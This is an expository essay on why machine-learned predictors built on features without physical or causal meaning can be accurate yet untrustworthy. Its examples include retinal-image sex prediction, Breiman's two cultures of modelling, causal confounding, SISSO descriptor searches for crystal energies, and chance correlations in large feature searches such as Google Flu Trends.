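# Why an accurate machine-learned predictor can be untrustworthy when its inputs have no physical or causal meaning

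## Input features, prediction and mechanism

A machine-learned predictor is a function that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Features are the numbers or codes that describe each case (chemists and materials scientists call them "descriptors"), and the predictor uses them to estimate an outcome, the quantity of interest. The outcome usually has a mechanism, which is the process in the world that produces it and would respond if someone changed its causes. A computer can fit a predictor even if the features play no part in that mechanism or have no known connection with it. Such predictors can still be very accurate, and statisticians have argued for at least 25 years about how far to trust them.

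In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) fitted neural networks to photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. Neural networks are functions made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with adjustable numbers called parameters. One of the outcomes they predicted was the patient's sex. The researchers tested the networks on people whose photographs were not used in the fitting, 12,026 from a British research cohort and 999 from an American eye-screening service. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both sets. This AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random member of one sex above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Ophthalmologists cannot tell men from women above chance level from such photographs, as Delavari, Ozturan and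 colleagues (2025) note in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

Nine years later, nobody can fully say which properties of a retinal image let a network predict a person's sex. Heat maps highlighted mostly the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they don't show which properties of that region matter. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still call the responsible features elusive. Their group had earlier measured 42 properties that an eye doctor could name, such as the angles of the vessels and the ovalness of the disc, and a regression on those predicted sex correctly for 80.4% of people over 40. They compare this with "97% accuracy" for the network, but that figure is an AUC of 0.97, and the share of correct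 predictions would normally be lower. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap, though some gap probably remains.

### Fitting and testing

The features in this example are the colour values of the image's pixels. Training starts from random parameters. For each photograph in turn, the computer calculates the network's prediction, compares it with the recorded sex and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole set many times. The training error is the average error on these photographs.

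A low training error is weak evidence that a model will predict well on new data, because the model may have overfitted, meaning that it fitted correlations that exist in the sample by chance and vanish in new data. Poplin and colleagues' network had 22 million parameters, enough to fit a great many such correlations. Users care about the expected error on new cases, and there are two common ways to estimate it. One is to set aside a test set before fitting. The other is cross-validation, which involves fitting the model on part of the data, measuring the error on the part left out, and repeating with different parts. Yamashita and colleagues used the most extreme form of cross-validation on 1,653 eyes, fitting the regression 1,653 times and leaving out a different eye each time.

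Both estimates assume that all cases are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, which Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, describes as the only assumption made by the theory of such methods. When a model is used on cases that differ from those it was fitted to, there is a distribution shift and the estimates no longer apply. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians fitted a network to 84,743 photographs from the British cohort and reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital, accuracy fell to 78.6%. The loss was concentrated in eyes with disease of the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, where accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 85.4% in healthy eyes. Cross-validation within the cohort cannot detect such a drop, because every left-out case comes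 from the same domain, or setting, as the rest. The drop might be avoided by using features that have invariance, meaning that the outcome depends on them in the same way in every domain.

### Three senses of "meaning"

People who call a model's inputs meaningless may mean that they lack physical meaning, causal meaning or legibility. A feature has physical meaning if it represents a measurable quantity, and causal meaning if changing it would change the outcome. It is legible if a person can read it and say what it stands for.

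A model can predict accurately from physically meaningful inputs without identifying a causal mechanism. The pressure and volume of a gas are both easy to measure, and a precise law relates them. But the law does not specify which one drives the other, as *Off-the-shelf deep learning is not enough* (Vasudevan, Ziatdinov and colleagues, 2020), an essay for materials scientists, points out. Pushing in a piston changes the pressure of the gas, while changing the pressure around a balloon changes its volume. The essay also cites the correlation between chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes. Chocolate consumption is a physical and easily understood feature, but eating more chocolate does not cause people to win Nobel prizes.

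A feature can become legible without any change to the model. Breiman analyses the survival of hepatitis patients with 19 features that he refers to by number, and a reader who meets "variable 12" cannot tell whether it is a symptom or a blood test. Looking up the name would make it legible without changing any predictions. Training the reader can have the same effect. In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari's group taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for retinal features identified through work with a network. Before the lesson they performed at chance level, no better than 31 non-experts, and afterwards they did significantly better. So if nobody can explain a feature, that may be due more to what experts have learned so far than to the feature itself.

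The weight on an input can also mislead when the input's meaning is clear. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a linear model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The weight therefore does not measure the effect of vaccination on flu risk.

The features that cause most of the argument lack at least one kind of meaning:

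| Kind of feature | Example | Physical? | Causal? | Legible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code | A customer's number at a film-rental service | No | No | No |
| Computed index | A score from compressing a large table of film ratings | No | Unclear | No |
| Pixel | Colour at one point of a retinal photograph | Yes | Not of the patient's sex | Not on its own |
| Learned embedding | The numbers a network computes from an image on the way to a prediction | No | No | Rarely |
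| Readable proxy | Asthma, as a predictor of death from pneumonia | Yes | Not in the way the fit suggests | Yes |

Codes and computed indices can predict better than features with obvious meaning. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) discusses the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for predicting film ratings at least 10% more accurately than the company's own system. The data contained little beyond user numbers, film titles and ratings. Many teams, including the winners, relied on singular value decomposition, which compresses the table of ratings into a few numbers per user and per film that need no interpretation. One leading team found that adding actors, directors and other film attributes, which surely have some bearing on taste, did not improve the accuracy of well-tuned models, presumably because the ratings already contained the same information.

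Models that take pixels or embeddings as inputs are hard to oversee. *Reading Race* (2021) reports that models can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images, although clinical experts cannot easily do so and medicine has no reliable imaging marker for it. If a diagnostic model used that ability and made errors for every Black patient, radiologists would have no way to notice, because they do not usually see demographic records. When the inputs are readable proxies, people can see what the model relies on and object. Lipton recounts a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a doctor can see at once that giving asthmatics lower priority for treatment would be wrong.

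### Observing a feature and changing it

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) gives an example with three variables: today's weather, wet ground and tomorrow's weather. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from today's weather to wet ground and another from today's weather to tomorrow's weather, but no arrow joins wet ground to tomorrow's weather. Today's weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes the other two vary together. Wet ground is a proxy, which means it carries information about a cause of tomorrow's weather without being a cause itself. Wetting the ground with a hose is an intervention, which removes the arrow into wet ground and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

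Suppose it rains on 25% of days, with a 70% chance of rain after a rainy day and 10% after a dry one. The ground is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. An observer who finds the ground wet can infer a 75% chance that it has rained today, and so a 55% chance of rain tomorrow. If the ground is dry, the chance of rain tomorrow is about 12%. Wet ground therefore predicts rain well, but wetting the ground with a hose leaves the chance of rain tomorrow at 25%.

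In symbols, let X be the feature, Y the outcome and W the confounder. The observer's quantity is the conditional expectation E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases that happen to have the value x. The quantity for the person with the hose is E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone sets X to x in every case. When W covers all the common causes, the two differ only in their weights:

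$$E[Y \mid X=x] = \sum_w E[Y \mid X=x, W=w]\,P(W=w \mid X=x)$$

$$E[Y \mid do(X=x)] = \sum_w E[Y \mid X=x, W=w]\,P(W=w)$$

Wet ground is evidence that it rained today, unless someone wet it deliberately. Ordinary fitting and cross-validation aim at predicting an outcome from inputs as they are observed. To estimate from the same data how the outcome would change if someone altered an input, an analyst needs to have measured the confounders, and the model's error rate cannot confirm that they were all measured.

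An outcome can also cause the feature used to predict it, a case that Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021) consider in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"*. Any summary of such a model, simple or complex, may look like the feature's influence on the outcome, but that reading is always wrong. The retinal predictor is very likely an example. A person's sex somehow shapes the retina, and altering the retina would not change the person's sex. Yamashita and colleagues suspect that hormones are responsible, though nobody has tested this directly. The direction of causation hardly matters for this outcome, because nobody wants to change it by intervening on the retina.

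The conditional expectation is the right quantity for deciding whether to take an umbrella or which patients on a ward need watching, provided conditions stay as they were when the data were collected. The interventional expectation is the right one for predicting what a drug, a policy or a repair would do. Problems arise when a prediction unintentionally becomes an intervention. Once a hospital uses the pneumonia model to decide who gets care, it changes the treatment that kept the asthmatics alive. Lipton's other example is credit scoring, where borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, which raises their score but not their ability to repay. Vasudevan and colleagues argue that a purely correlative model remains extremely useful as long as the confounders stay constant and the observations keep the same biases.

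### Modelling to predict and modelling to explain

Breiman pictured nature as a black box that takes in features and produces outcomes. One culture of statisticians, which he guessed included 98% of them, assumes a formula for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. The other culture treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function that predicts new cases well.

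Leo Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from an assumed formula describe the formula, and may be false if it copies nature badly. The usual checks seldom reveal this problem. In his simulation with seven features, standard tests did not reject a straight-line relation until the true one was extremely curved. Measuring accuracy on left-out cases can make a model's failure visible. On the hepatitis data, logistic regression, the standard formula in medicine, misclassified 17.4% of left-out patients, while calling everyone a survivor would have misclassified 20.6%. Researchers would have drawn medical conclusions from a model that had extracted very little information from the data. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reduced the error to 12.3%.

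At least one of Breiman's own successes relied on knowledge of the mechanism. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he helped build a predictor that used a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of its fragments) to predict whether the compound contained chlorine. Its 1,500 yes–no questions incorporated research on the marks chlorine leaves in a spectrum, and it was right 95% of the time. An attempt to forecast Los Angeles ozone from more than 450 weather variables failed, with too many false alarms.

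The best reply came from D. R. Cox, in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. Cox conceded that a purely empirical black box may be preferable for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where the new situation closely resembles the old. But he argued that much prediction is different, such as predicting how an epidemic will develop or what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. The data bear on such questions only indirectly, and without some understanding of the process the answers become more and more tentative. In the notation above, the X-ray question is about do(X = x). Bradley Efron, also commenting, allowed that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses, but held that most statistical surveys ultimately seek causes.

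A linear regression can describe mere association just as well as a forest can, and Bonvini and colleagues suspect that people commonly misread a forest's importance scores as causes, much as they have long misread regression coefficients. Breiman's two cultures therefore don't correspond to description and causation. Judea Pearl (2020), a leading theorist of causal models, recalls in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* that he first read Breiman's paper in much that way, although the word "cause" did not explicitly appear in it.

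Shmueli divides modelling more cleanly, by aim instead of technique. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal explanations, while predictive modelling applies a model or algorithm to predict new observations. An explanatory modeller starts from a theory, picks features for their role in it and checks the theory against existing data. A predictive modeller can learn the function from the data and needs only features that are associated with the outcome and available when the prediction is made. A cause may not be available by then. For example, the barrel helps explain a wine's quality, but a forecaster cannot use it while the grapes are still on the vine.

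The aims also part over error. For squared error, the expected error on a new case is the sum of three terms: the noise in the outcome, the square of the bias (how far the model is wrong on average) and the variance (how much the fit would change from one sample to another). Explanation calls for low bias. Prediction calls for a low total, and can accept some bias in exchange for less variance. Shmueli works through a case in which the true model has two features, both with real effects, and a rival leaves out the second. The false model predicts better whenever

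$$\sigma^2 > \beta_2^2\, S$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, β₂ the true effect of the omitted feature, and S the amount of variation in that feature, summed over the sample, that the remaining feature does not share. Noisy data, a weak effect, closely correlated features or a small sample can each tip the balance. So even with no distribution shift at all, the more accurate of two models need not be the truer one.

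Shmueli still values both explanation and prediction, and ranks neither above the other. A science needs explanation to test its theories. Prediction checks those theories against reality, shows how predictable a phenomenon is, and can reveal patterns that no theory had proposed. Navigators kept using Ptolemy's astronomy long after its account of the heavens had been proved wrong. It served them because they only needed to know where a light in the sky would appear, not what would happen if something moved it. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions and asks researchers to report both for a model.

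## The argument from materials science

When conditions are expected to stay the same, people can often predict well without knowing the mechanism. Materials scientists can rarely rely on this, because they want to know about compounds that nobody has made yet. *Big Data of Materials Science* (Ghiringhelli, Vybiral and colleagues, 2014), a letter published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2015, objected that researchers in the field usually chose descriptors without showing that they were better than the alternatives. It argued that if the scientific link between the descriptor and the mechanism is unclear, the causality of the learned relation is uncertain, and it is doubtful whether anyone should trust the model's predictions about new materials or draw scientific conclusions from it. The letter used 82 simple crystals to show how to find a better descriptor.

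### Rocksalt or zincblende

Each of the 82 materials combines an atom A and an atom B that have eight outer electrons between them. Examples include table salt, gallium arsenide and diamond, in which A and B are both carbon. Such materials mostly crystallise in the rocksalt structure, where each atom has six nearest neighbours, or the zincblende structure, where it has four. The outcome to predict is ΔE, the energy of the rocksalt structure minus the energy of the zincblende structure. If ΔE is positive, zincblende is more stable.

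The authors calculated ΔE with density functional theory, a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons. Predicting ΔE requires high accuracy because this energy difference is at most 0.001% of the total energy of a single atom. *Learning physical descriptors for materials science by compressed sensing* (2016), a longer follow-up by Ghiringhelli, Vybiral and colleagues, gives a baseline root-mean-square error of 0.44 electronvolts (eV) for predicting zero for every compound. The errors below are also root-mean-square errors unless stated otherwise.

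Physicists had long worked on the simpler problem of predicting which crystal structure a compound forms. In 1970 J. C. Phillips and J. A. van Vechten found two numbers that, when plotted, cleanly separated 68 compounds by structure. But those numbers are calculated from the crystal's dielectric constant and the distance between its atoms, so finding them for a new compound takes about as much work as finding the structure itself.

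### Four conditions on a descriptor

Ghiringhelli and colleagues proposed four conditions that a descriptor should meet:

- It uniquely characterises the material and the elementary processes relevant to the property.
- Similar materials have similar descriptor values, and very different materials have very different ones.
- Finding the descriptor takes less calculation than finding the property.
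- The descriptor contains as few numbers as the desired accuracy allows.

An obvious candidate is the pair of nuclear charges, Z_A and Z_B, which are the numbers of protons in the two nuclei. They identify the compound completely and cost nothing to look up. The authors fitted ΔE to them by kernel ridge regression, in which the prediction for a compound with descriptor d is a weighted sum over the N compounds in the training data:

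$$P(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - d\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Compounds whose descriptors lie close to d contribute most, and σ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. Because each compound has its own adjustable weight c, the function can pass almost exactly through the data. The error on the 82 compounds was 0.0002 eV. When a random 10% of the compounds were left out and predicted by a model refitted to the rest, the average error over 150 repetitions was 0.19 eV.

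The method treats nearby descriptors as a sign of similar behaviour, and nuclear charges are a bad guide to that. Carbon (6) and silicon (14) are chemically alike, while fluorine (9) and sodium (11) could hardly be more different. Other descriptors had larger errors on the data used for fitting, but smaller ones on compounds left out:

| Descriptor | Type of fit | Error on fitted data (eV) | Cross-validation error (eV) |
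|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear charges Z_A, Z_B | Kernel | 0.0002 | 0.19 |
| Two combinations of atomic radii, published in 1980 | Kernel | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Selected by search, one number | Linear | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Selected by search, two numbers | Linear | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Selected by search, three numbers | Linear | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Selected by search, five numbers | Linear | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The contrast between nuclear charges and the selected pair is partly due to the fitting method. The follow-up tuned the kernel method by leaving out one compound at a time, which reduced the error for nuclear charges to 0.13 eV, compared with 0.10 eV for the selected pair using the same method. The 1980 radii also predict slightly better than the selected pair. The follow-up defends its own descriptor on the grounds that a systematic search found it among many options and that it works in a simple linear formula.

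### How the search works

The study started with 23 primary features expected to matter on physical grounds. Fourteen describe the isolated atoms A and B, seven for each: the ionisation potential IP, the electron affinity EA, the energies of the highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron levels, and the radii r_s, r_p and r_d at which the outer s, p and d electrons are most likely to be. The other nine describe the two-atom molecules AA, BB and AB.

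Next they combined these features by arithmetic into about 10,000 candidates. They took sums and differences only of quantities with the same units, and also used squares, exponentials and ratios. Ten thousand candidates form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical. To get a shortlist, the authors used LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which finds the coefficients c that minimise

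$$\|P - Dc\|_2^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1$$

P lists the 82 values of ΔE, and D is a table with a row for each compound and a column for each candidate. The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second is a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. When λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero. As λ falls, candidates enter the formula, and the first 25 to 30 were kept.

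Finally, they fitted ordinary least-squares models to every candidate, pair and triple on the shortlist and kept those with the lowest error. Thirty candidates form only 435 pairs, so testing them all is practical. This step is necessary because LASSO can choose badly among correlated candidates. In a small trial with six atomic radii, r_s(B) and r_p(B) had a correlation of 0.996 across the compounds. The best three-radius formula used the small difference between them, which required coefficients of about +1.3 and −1.3. LASSO penalises large coefficients, so it selected a different trio with a slightly larger error.

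The search selected two fractions, here called x₁ and x₂:

$$x_1 = \frac{EA(B) - IP(B)}{r_p(A)^2}$$

$$x_2 = \frac{|r_p(B) - r_s(A)|}{\exp(r_s(A))}$$

The follow-up gives the fitted formula, with energies in eV and radii in ångströms:

$$\Delta E = 0.113\,x_1 + 1.542\,x_2 - 0.137$$

The authors treat IP and EA as orbital energies, which makes the first numerator positive. The three-number descriptor adds |r_p(B) − r_s(B)| / exp(r_d(A)). The authors relate the first numerator to the band gap of element B, and the numerator of the added fraction to the size mismatch between B's s and p orbitals. They concede that no transparent physical model justifies the formula as a whole.

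Some of the formula's details clearly come from the list of operations the search could use. An earlier round of the search produced r_s(A)², which exp(r_s(A)) replaced once the list included exponentials. The exponential of a length also depends on the unit. Writing exp(r) with r in ångströms amounts to dividing r by exactly one ångström, and there is no physical reason for that length to appear.

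### Stability as a sign of causality

Ghiringhelli and colleagues then asked whether the descriptor was causal. They repeated the whole selection procedure in each of the 150 cross-validation splits, and it selected the same two-number descriptor every time. When they added random noise of up to 0.1 eV to the values of ΔE, it still selected that descriptor 93% of the time. They took this stability, together with the formula's simplicity and small number of fitted parameters, as an indication that the descriptor was "causal (physically meaningful)". This wording equates causal meaning with physical meaning.

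Stability is evidence that the choice does not depend on a few compounds or on small errors in the calculations. But it cannot replace an intervention, because every resample comes from the same 82 compounds and preserves the relations among their features. Wetting the ground with a hose doesn't cause rain, but if a weather record includes wet ground and not today's rain, wet ground will stay the best predictor of tomorrow's rain no matter which random tenth of the days someone leaves out.

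The crystals have a similar causal structure. In the follow-up, Ghiringhelli and colleagues warn that formulas found in this way "cannot be automatically regarded as physical laws". The primary features and ΔE come from the same quantum equations, whose only physically relevant inputs are the nuclear charges, so the nuclear charges are a common cause of the descriptor and the outcome. A free atom's ionisation potential is a proxy for how that atom will behave in a crystal, and nobody can change it while leaving the atom's radii alone. A chemist can replace one element with another, but that changes all of the features together. The formula may be a good guide to such replacements without describing how any single feature acts.

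Correlated candidates make stability harder to interpret. If two candidates carry nearly the same information, small changes in the data can change which one the method selects, even if one is a real cause. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Descriptor Non-Uniqueness in Symbolic Regression*, tested this on artificial data in which two features determined the outcome and a decoy merely correlated with one of them. With 80 cases per data set, the method recovered the true pair almost every time at correlations up to 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99 and with strong noise, it did so in 83.5% of trials. The true features were always among the candidates. If the feature correlated with the decoy had been missing, the method would probably have chosen the decoy very consistently, because it would have been the best substitute.

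The stability of the crystal descriptor also depends on the other candidates in the pool. In the follow-up, the 93% figure applies to a pool of about 1,500 candidates, and it falls to 86% with about 2,900. When the search could use each element's row and group in the periodic table, the difference between B's row and group numbers replaced the difference between its ionisation potential and electron affinity in the best one-number descriptor. The new descriptor had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one and a slightly lower average error, although its largest error was worse. Subtracting a group number from a row number has no obvious physical meaning. The two- and three-number descriptors stayed the same.

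Removing diamond alone changed the best pair, and the new pair was selected in only 39% of resamples. Ordinary resampling, which leaves out a random tenth of the compounds, omits diamond about one time in ten, so it seldom reveals this dependence. The change was modest in physical terms, since the gap between B's electron levels replaced the closely related IP(B) − EA(B).

Cross-validation also left one step of the search untested. The search built its pool of candidates in rounds, using the results of each round to choose which candidates to offer in the next. The final selection was repeated for every split, but the earlier rounds, which had used all the compounds, were not. *A critical assessment of bonding descriptors for predicting materials properties* (2026) warns that any pre-screening of descriptors biases the resulting formulas to some degree. The reported errors and the perfect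 stability score are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

### Nuclear charges and the periodic table

The failure of the nuclear charges fits poorly with the letter's argument. No other feature in the study has a better claim to causal meaning, since changing a nucleus changes the compound and its energies. Yet 82 examples are too few to learn the complicated relation between the charges and ΔE. Atomic radii and ionisation potentials help because a quantum calculation on each free atom already captures part of that relation. A clear link to the mechanism is therefore not enough to make a predictor accurate. Only the first of the letter's four conditions for a descriptor concerns the mechanism, while the others make the descriptor easy to learn from and quick to compute.

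The letter's own example of a descriptor, the periodic table, also fits its argument poorly. The table describes each element by a row and a column. Dmitri Mendeleev and others arranged the 56 elements known about 150 years ago by weight and chemical behaviour. From the gaps, chemists could infer that elements were missing and roughly what their chemistry would be. The explanation, that electrons occupy shells, came about 50 years later with quantum mechanics. Until then, chemists had a descriptor that predicted new cases well but whose connection to the mechanism was unknown, and on a strict reading of the letter's argument, they should have doubted those predictions.

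The history better supports a weaker claim, that without an explanation it is hard to know in advance where a pattern will stop holding. Chemists came to trust the periodic table because its predictions held for elements outside the data, which is a much harder test than predicting a random tenth of the known cases.

In the follow-up, Ghiringhelli and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the materials that contain carbon (diamond, silicon carbide, germanium carbide and tin carbide), repeating the search and predicting all four. The resulting formula correctly favoured zincblende each time but underestimated ΔE by 28% to 49%. For diamond it gave 1.37 eV, against a true value of 2.64 eV. The kernel model based on nuclear charges came much closer for diamond, at 2.38 eV. But when only diamond and boron nitride were removed, the same kind of model gave 0.56 eV for diamond, while the formula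 gave 1.44 eV. With so few cases, the kernel model's one good extrapolation could easily be luck.

### From LASSO to SISSO

LASSO breaks down when the pool grows beyond a few thousand candidates or when many of them are correlated. Ouyang, Curtarolo and colleagues (2017), in *SISSO*, introduced a replacement that can search up to 100 billion. The name stands for "sure independence screening and sparsifying operator". A program first builds candidates by applying arithmetic operations to the primary features over and over, discarding combinations with inconsistent units. The search then has four steps:

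1. Rank all candidates by the strength of their correlation with the outcome, and keep the top group.
2. Choose the best single candidate and calculate the residuals, the part of the outcome that it fails to predict.
3. Rank all candidates again by their correlation with the residuals, and add the new top group to the shortlist.
4. Try every pair on the combined shortlist, keep the best, and repeat the process for triples and larger sets.

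A pool of this size is bound to contain many chance correlations. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the search 82 times on the same 82 compounds, leaving out a different compound each time. They recovered the original one-number descriptor 79 times, the pair 73 times and the triple 58 times, so removing a single compound changed the triple in 24 cases. They found this stability remarkable given so many candidates, and argued that a different choice need not mean overfitting, since several formulas may approximate the same relation. They also wrote that the equations are "not necessarily unique". Cross-validation favoured the pair, and adding a third number mostly made the largest errors worse.

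The same paper reports a test that comes closer to an intervention. It uses SISSO to separate 299 compounds into metals and non-metals, with 99.0% accuracy on the training data. One of the inputs is the packing fraction, the share of the crystal's volume that its atoms fill. The data did not include pressure, but squeezing a crystal raises its packing fraction, so the researchers could raise this input and check whether the prediction changed correctly. The model reproduced the change from insulator to metal in all three training compounds known to undergo it (mercury telluride, cadmium telluride and gallium arsenide), and it correctly classified some materials that remain insulators under pressure. The descriptor for ΔE could not pass such a test, because squeezing a crystal does not alter the properties of free atoms. Three known transitions are a small sample, and the researchers had included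 the packing fraction because they already expected it to matter. Still, the model had to predict the effect of a change that it had not been fitted to, which resampling never requires.

### Rival formulas and new compounds

A 2026 study by Bhattacharjee gives more reason to doubt that the best formula in such a search is the only good one. He studied the magnetism of 88 Heusler alloys, a family of compounds with three elements. After SISSO had screened the candidates, he calculated the probability of every remaining pair of formulas. The best pair had a probability of 53%, and the eight most probable pairs together reached 95%. These probabilities leave out part of the uncertainty because they cover only formulas that survived the screening. Two of the leading candidates had a correlation of 0.943, even though one equals the other multiplied by a number that varies between alloys. Using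 three formulas instead of two reduced the error on the fitted data from 0.52 to 0.41 Bohr magnetons per formula unit, but raised it from 0.61 to 0.74 on alloys left out of the fit, although Bhattacharjee tried only one division of the data.

Kumar, Forti and colleagues (2026), including Ghiringhelli, also re-examined the original 82 compounds in *Machine-learning octet AB-type binary compounds across chemical space with domain knowledge*. They added features that describe the bonds between A and B, which they obtained from a simplified calculation of the electrons in the crystal. On left-out compounds, the best model had an average error of 0.046 eV, compared with 0.139 eV for a model with the three features from 2015.

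Those figures exaggerate the improvement. The original linear formula had an error of only 0.08 eV with the same three features. Kumar and colleagues also chose their features using all the compounds before splitting the data, and they excluded splits in which a model did worse than predicting the average. In their conclusion, they report that the error fell from 0.080 to 0.029 eV, but the new figure leaves out four unusual materials, including diamond, that the old one includes. Better knowledge of bonding probably does help, but these comparisons don't show how much.

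Kumar and colleagues also ran SISSO thousands of times on different subsets of the data. Across 54,000 selections, it picked more than 3,500 distinct terms, and the most common made up only about 4% of the selections. These counts combine runs with nine different sets of available features, which inflates the variety. Even so, the selections were far from the perfect stability that the 2015 letter offered as a sign of causality.

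All of these tests left out members of the same set of compounds. *ML-guided screening of chalcogenide perovskites as solar energy materials* (2026) reports how an older formula performed on a different family. Perovskites are compounds with a crystal structure that interests solar-cell researchers, and a "tolerance factor" is a formula for predicting which compounds will adopt it. In 2019 Bartel and colleagues used SISSO to find a tolerance factor for oxides and halides. On a set of halides and chalcogenides (compounds of sulphur and its heavier relatives), it was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Goldschmidt's traditional factor. A new SISSO formula reached 91.2%, but its developers derived it from halides and chalcogenides, so that score is weak evidence about how it would do on another family.

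If several formulas fit equally well, researchers can keep them all and use the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *Materials-Discovery Workflows Guided by Symbolic Regression* (2024) describes a search for oxides that survive in acid, in which the researchers trained groups of SISSO models to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They used these estimates to help decide which oxides to calculate next, then added the results to the data and retrained the models. Each round therefore tested the formulas on compounds that had not been used to fit them.

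## Why a close fit does not single out a mechanism

Kumar and colleagues could not have told from the quality of the fits which of SISSO's thousands of terms, if any, reflected the mechanism. This problem is common for two statistical reasons. A search through enough candidates will find some that fit by chance, and even with enough data to rule out chance, many different functions may predict the outcome about equally well.

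### The best of many random features

Suppose a researcher has n outcomes and M candidate features, and every feature is a column of random numbers unrelated to the outcome. Each feature will still have some correlation r with the outcomes in the sample, because random numbers rarely cancel out exactly. Over many repetitions r averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. When n is large, z = √n · r behaves like a standard normal variable, for which

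$$P(|z| > t) \le e^{-t^2/2}$$

The expected number of features with |z| above t is therefore at most M times the right-hand side. That falls to one when t = √(2 ln M), and drops very quickly beyond it, so the strongest correlation in the whole collection should be around

$$\max |r| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}}$$

In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) prove the sharper result that, for independent features, n times the square of the largest correlation is close to 2 ln M − ln ln M.

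The crystal study had 82 outcomes and about 10,000 candidate features. If every feature were noise, the simple formula would put the strongest correlation at 0.47 and the sharper formula would put it at 0.44, while an exact calculation for normally distributed features gives a median of 0.42. A correlation of at least 0.42 would occur by luck about once in 14,000 attempts if a researcher tested a single feature chosen in advance, but half the time if the researcher kept the best of 10,000.

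Because M enters through its logarithm, the best correlation expected by chance grows slowly with the size of the search. With 100 billion independent candidates, the most that SISSO can handle, it would typically reach 0.67 on 82 compounds. Combining features raises the correlation that chance can produce. Fan and colleagues show that the squared correlation for the best set of s features is roughly the sum of the s largest squared values of z, divided by n. With 10,000 noise features and 82 outcomes, the correlation is about 0.6 for the best pair and 0.7 for the best three.

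The crystal candidates were not independent, since the program built them all from 23 primary features. Two nearly identical features give only one chance of a lucky match, so the effective M was below 10,000. But even if the candidates were equivalent to just 1,000 independent features, the typical best correlation would fall only from 0.42 to 0.37. Fan and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 features, and their results did not change much when half of the features had correlations of 0.8 with one another.

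Luck cannot plausibly account for the crystal descriptor's fit, so the data clearly contain a real relation, whatever explains it. A correlation of 0.42 reduces the prediction error by about 10%, and the best three noise features would reduce it by about 30%. The one-number descriptor reduced it by roughly two-thirds. The last figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the baseline error comes from predicting zero instead of the average.

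Fan and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from 90 people and used LASSO to predict the activity of one gene from that of 47,292 others. LASSO selected 25 genes, and a regression on those 25 gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed values, leaving 15% of the variance unexplained. But the best of 47,292 independent noise features would typically explain about a fifth of the variance by chance. If a researcher kept adding whichever noise feature best fitted the remaining variance, 25 of them would usually leave much less than 15% unexplained. Real genes are correlated, so the comparison is rough, but the fit alone is weak evidence that these 25 genes matter. As a better benchmark, Fan and colleagues propose replacing the outcomes with random numbers, keeping the real features, and measuring how good a fit the same search finds. Outcome shuffling is a similar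 test in which the analyst randomly reassigns the real outcomes instead.

Irrelevant features can also look like a genuine cause by chance. In *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) simulated 60 cases with 6,400 independent features and looked for the four that together best matched an unrelated feature. The match was so close that if the unrelated feature had been a gene responsible for a disease, a researcher could not have told it apart from the four irrelevant ones.

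### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published such figures, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points. According to the "Forecasting and nowcasting" section of *Bit by Bit*, a book on social research, the data came from 2003 to 2007 and the engineers kept 45 queries.

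With those numbers, the formula for independent noise gives a best correlation of only about 0.17. This doesn't show that the engineers had enough data, because the formula assumes independent outcomes, and in flu figures each week resembles the one before and each winter resembles the last. If the 1,152 points held as much information as 50 independent ones, the best of 50 million noise series would typically reach about 0.7.

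Some of the matches were due to a confounder, the season, rather than luck. Searches about high school basketball followed the flu closely because both peak in winter. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but they could only remove the ones that looked odd to them.

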